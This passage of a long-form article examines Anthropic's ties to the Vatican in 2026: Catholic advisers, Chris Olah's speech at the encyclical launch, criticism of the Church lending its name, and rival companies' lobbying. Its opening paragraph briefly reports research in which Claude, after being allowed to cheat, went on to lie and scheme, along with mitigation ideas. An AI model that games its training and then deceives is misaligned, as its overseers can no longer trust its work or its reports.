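McGuire's influence is easier to trace. Olah had told him about research in which Claude, once allowed to cheat, went on to lie and scheme. Olah's theory is that the model infers from its cheating that it is a bad character and then behaves like one. McGuire suggested teaching Claude the Catholic idea of mercy, in which a good person can sin and be forgiven, because people behave better when they have some hope of forgiveness. In April 2026 Olah was still considering whether to use the idea in training, and he or a colleague was emailing McGuire about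 once a week.

Outside advice has already shaped an experiment at Anthropic, though no one has said that it came from the Catholic advisers. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes talks with people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. In one session, scholars of neuroscience and character formation discussed how a mentor can act as an external conscience. Anthropic's researchers then gave Claude a tool it could call mid-task for a short reminder of its ethical commitments. When they built the tool into Claude's decision process, misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests. They do not yet know how much of the improvement comes from the reminder and how much from the pause. The company says it does not want to align Claude with any one tradition, so the Church is one of many advisers.

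### What the link means for the seminar remark

The published accounts of the seminar do not mention any of this. Vatican News introduced Tighe only by his post in the dicastery, and a reader of the coverage would have taken him for an outside observer. Nobody was hiding the connection, since the acknowledgements had been public for nearly six weeks, and Tighe may have told the audience about it himself.

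He had met one of Anthropic's founders, formed a high opinion of him, and commented on the document meant to shape the company's product. None of the accounts mentions any payment. Court records confirm his statement that the government pressed Anthropic to drop its restrictions, but the connection is relevant to his choice of example and to his description of Anthropic as a company founded to promote more ethical AI, which is how the company describes itself. He knew the people on one side of the dispute, and there is no sign that he had heard the Pentagon's case from anyone who believed it. Vatican News should have told its readers about his connection to the company.

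### Olah at the Vatican

On 25 May 2026, Olah spoke at the presentation of Pope Leo's encyclical on AI. Leo attended, becoming the first pope to take part in presenting an encyclical. Anthropic was the only AI company with a speaker.

Olah began by admitting that every leading AI laboratory, "including Anthropic", works under incentives and constraints that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing". He named the pressure to stay commercially viable and at the front of research, geopolitical pressure, and pride and ambition. However sincere the people in the laboratories are, he said, "we will always be influenced by those incentives". He concluded that AI needs people outside those incentives who will say hard things, and asked for "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend".

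Tighe had made nearly the same diagnosis in March, but it carries more weight from someone who works under those pressures. If the incentives always have some influence, Anthropic's assurances about its own limits deserve less weight. Its decision in February to drop a commitment on catastrophic risk, for which it cited competition, is an example of that influence. But the admission carried little risk for the man who made it. He gave no instance of Anthropic doing the wrong thing, and critics who depend on an invitation cannot make a company do anything.

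Olah asked the Church to help share the gains of AI with poor countries, imagine how families might flourish alongside it, and discern what AI models are. He said his team had found "evidence of introspection" in models, and internal states that work like joy, fear or grief, but he did not know what this meant. He did not mention the Pentagon, weapons or surveillance.

A disagreement lay behind that passage. In September The New York Times reported that Olah, who is an atheist, had read an advance copy of the encyclical and was so alarmed by Leo's position against AI consciousness that he proposed withdrawing Anthropic from the event. He went ahead because he felt a responsibility to voice his concerns, according to The Catholic Herald's *Anthropic co-founder nearly pulled out of Magnifica Humanitas launch* (2026). Catholic Culture's *Anthropic cofounder made case to Vatican that AI could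 be conscious* quotes the newspaper as saying that, once in Rome, he and his team "lobbied the Pope's advisers" to take the possibility of AI consciousness seriously. Leo had signed the text ten days before the presentation, so lobbying at that stage could not have changed it. Still, Olah's team was trying to persuade the Church, too. The News International's *Could AI be conscious?* (2026) reports that some of the company's meetings with religious scholars took place under non-disclosure agreements, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge who was influencing whom.

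### Whether the Church lent Anthropic its good name

The day after the presentation, the Italian Catholic site La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana published the sharpest criticism of it. Zambrano (2026), in *Il Papa e il miliardario ateo*, asks where dialogue ends and marketing begins. He compares the scene to Leo XIII presenting his encyclical on workers beside the arms manufacturer Krupp, or Paul VI presenting his on contraception beside the makers of the first birth control pill. He argues that a conference could reasonably include an interested party, but this was the official launch of papal teaching. He adds that some bishops might come away thinking Claude was slightly more Catholic than other AIs.

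Zambrano also points out that Anthropic has taken on national security work, which is hard to reconcile with Leo's call to "disarm" AI, though he acknowledges the company's two limits. AFP found similar unease inside the Church, where some people spoke of "pope washing" ahead of Anthropic's public share sale.

Anthropic made use of the occasion by posting the speech among its company announcements, as *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical* (2026), and describing the appearance as part of its own initiative to widen the conversation about AI.

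Tighe answers that the Church should talk to the people who build AI "to offer them that support, that moral backing for their desire to do good". This concedes more of Zambrano's objection than it rebuts, because Zambrano thinks the Church should not have given moral backing. Tighe was speaking of individuals' intentions, and he may be right about Olah's. But the public sees a company beside a pope, and the company keeps the benefit even if its intentions change.

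McGuire defended talking to the AI companies by recalling Northern Ireland, where people treated anyone who talked to the enemy as an enemy. Peace required such talks, he told Crux (*Silicon Valley priest says Big Tech is open to Vatican on AI*, 2026), and the companies "are building our future with or without us". This is a good argument for meeting them, but it doesn't explain why one of them should share a platform with the Pope.

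McGuire said the Vatican chose Anthropic because of its work on safety. He said that about 60 of the world's hundred or so engineers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, work there. The figure is rough and comes from a friend of the company. An unnamed Vatican official told reporters that there had been only one place and that "you can't dialogue with everyone, you have to dialogue with one". That contradicts McGuire's account of a two-day session at which he, Tighe and Green spent the first day with Anthropic and the second with other companies, including OpenAI and Google.

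Anthropic's closeness to the Church does not seem to have softened Church doctrine. Leo denounced the concentration of technological power in a few private companies, then gave the floor to a founder of one of them. Not everyone in Tighe's dicastery has warmed to Claude, either. Four days after the seminar, Father Jean Gové, who coordinates the dicastery's European AI research group, read parts of the constitution aloud to Dominicans and philosophers in Rome, and they laughed, Mares reported. Cardinal Blase Cupich of Chicago, an adviser to the Pope, admits that companies could manipulate the relationship but thinks the Church should "stay in the game".

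Publicly praising a company makes it harder for an adviser to criticise it later. By Olah's argument, the Church is useful to Anthropic only if it remains willing to criticise the company.

### Other companies and the US embassy

Anthropic's competitors also had access to the Vatican that spring. Politico's *Silicon Valley Takes Its AI Pitch to Pope Leo* (2026) describes a quiet lobbying push before the encyclical. On 29 April, Salobir took representatives of Meta, Google and Amazon to meet the Pope briefly. They then spent hours at the French embassy to the Holy See with Paolo Ruffini, the Vatican's head of communications, discussing child protection and, more broadly, AI's effects on human relationships. Salobir chairs the executive committee of a foundation whose members include Google and Palantir.

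The US embassy to the Holy See also hosted a conference, "AI and the Future of Work", at the Pontifical Gregorian University on 5 May, with five other embassies as partners. Vatican City State's *The AI and the Future of Work* lists Salobir, Paolo Benanti and George Osborne, a former British chancellor who manages OpenAI's relations with governments, among the speakers. Osborne gave the closing keynote, Zeale reported, and the US ambassador, Brian Burch, spoke on humility. During the embassy's series of events that month, Osborne also discussed the future worker with Tighe, including the risk that AI could deepen inequality.

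Noam Yuchtman, an economist who spoke at one of the events, told Politico that the outreach was partly meant to show the Vatican that there are "individuals and companies with an ethical approach to AI". By then OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms, and Anthropic was suing the government. Nobody has said that the embassy chose a speaker from OpenAI for that reason, and OpenAI is a natural participant in a conference on work. But the topic let American officials talk to the Church about AI without discussing weapons.

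### Teaching, diplomacy and Washington's reply

Papal teaching influences companies slowly and indirectly. Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical did not bind any factory owner, but Catholics carried its ideas into politics, and one of them, Monsignor John Ryan, wrote one of America's first minimum-wage laws. Leo XIV may hope for something similar. McLellan reports in *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical* that both men had endorsed Leo XIV's own encyclical within three months of its publication. Endorsements require little of the people who make them, and it is too early to tell whether the encyclical will lead to laws.

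Some people in the industry are hostile. When Leo called for "moral discernment" in AI development in November 2025, the investor Marc Andreessen answered with a mocking image he later deleted. The Church's moral authority has the most influence on people who already want its good opinion, as Olah does, and much less on companies or governments that don't.

The Church means to reach the rest through diplomacy. The Irish Times reads the encyclical as an attempt to build momentum for a binding international agreement, probably through the United Nations, although Leo himself writes of a "crisis of multilateralism". On 16 September Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Holy See's Secretary of State and chief diplomat, called for common rules made with "everyone's involvement" at a conference in the Italian parliament. He worried that some countries, which he did not name, "want to go it alone", according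 to The Catholic Herald's *Cardinal Parolin on AI*. He also said he hoped that the AI companies asking for regulation had ethical reasons, which suggests that he was not sure.

Parolin spoke with an authority on relations between states that Tighe did not have in March, but the Holy See cannot offer a government anything in return for its signature. Tighe told The Irish Times that the Church can say what humanity should aspire to, but "we can't on our own bring that about".

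President Trump and Vice President JD Vance have responded publicly to Pope Leo, but neither addressed the Holy See's case against autonomous weapons, and the US government does not appear to have answered it formally. In April, Trump complained of "a pope who criticizes the president of the United States" and said he was "not a big fan". Fortune (2026) reported that their quarrel had grown since the start of the war in Iran, and in May Leo condemned investment in AI and high-tech weaponry as leading to a "spiral of annihilation". Vance, a convert to Catholicism, was more polite. Before the encyclical came out, he called it "a very, very important document" and said he would probably agree with some of its insights and perhaps not with others.
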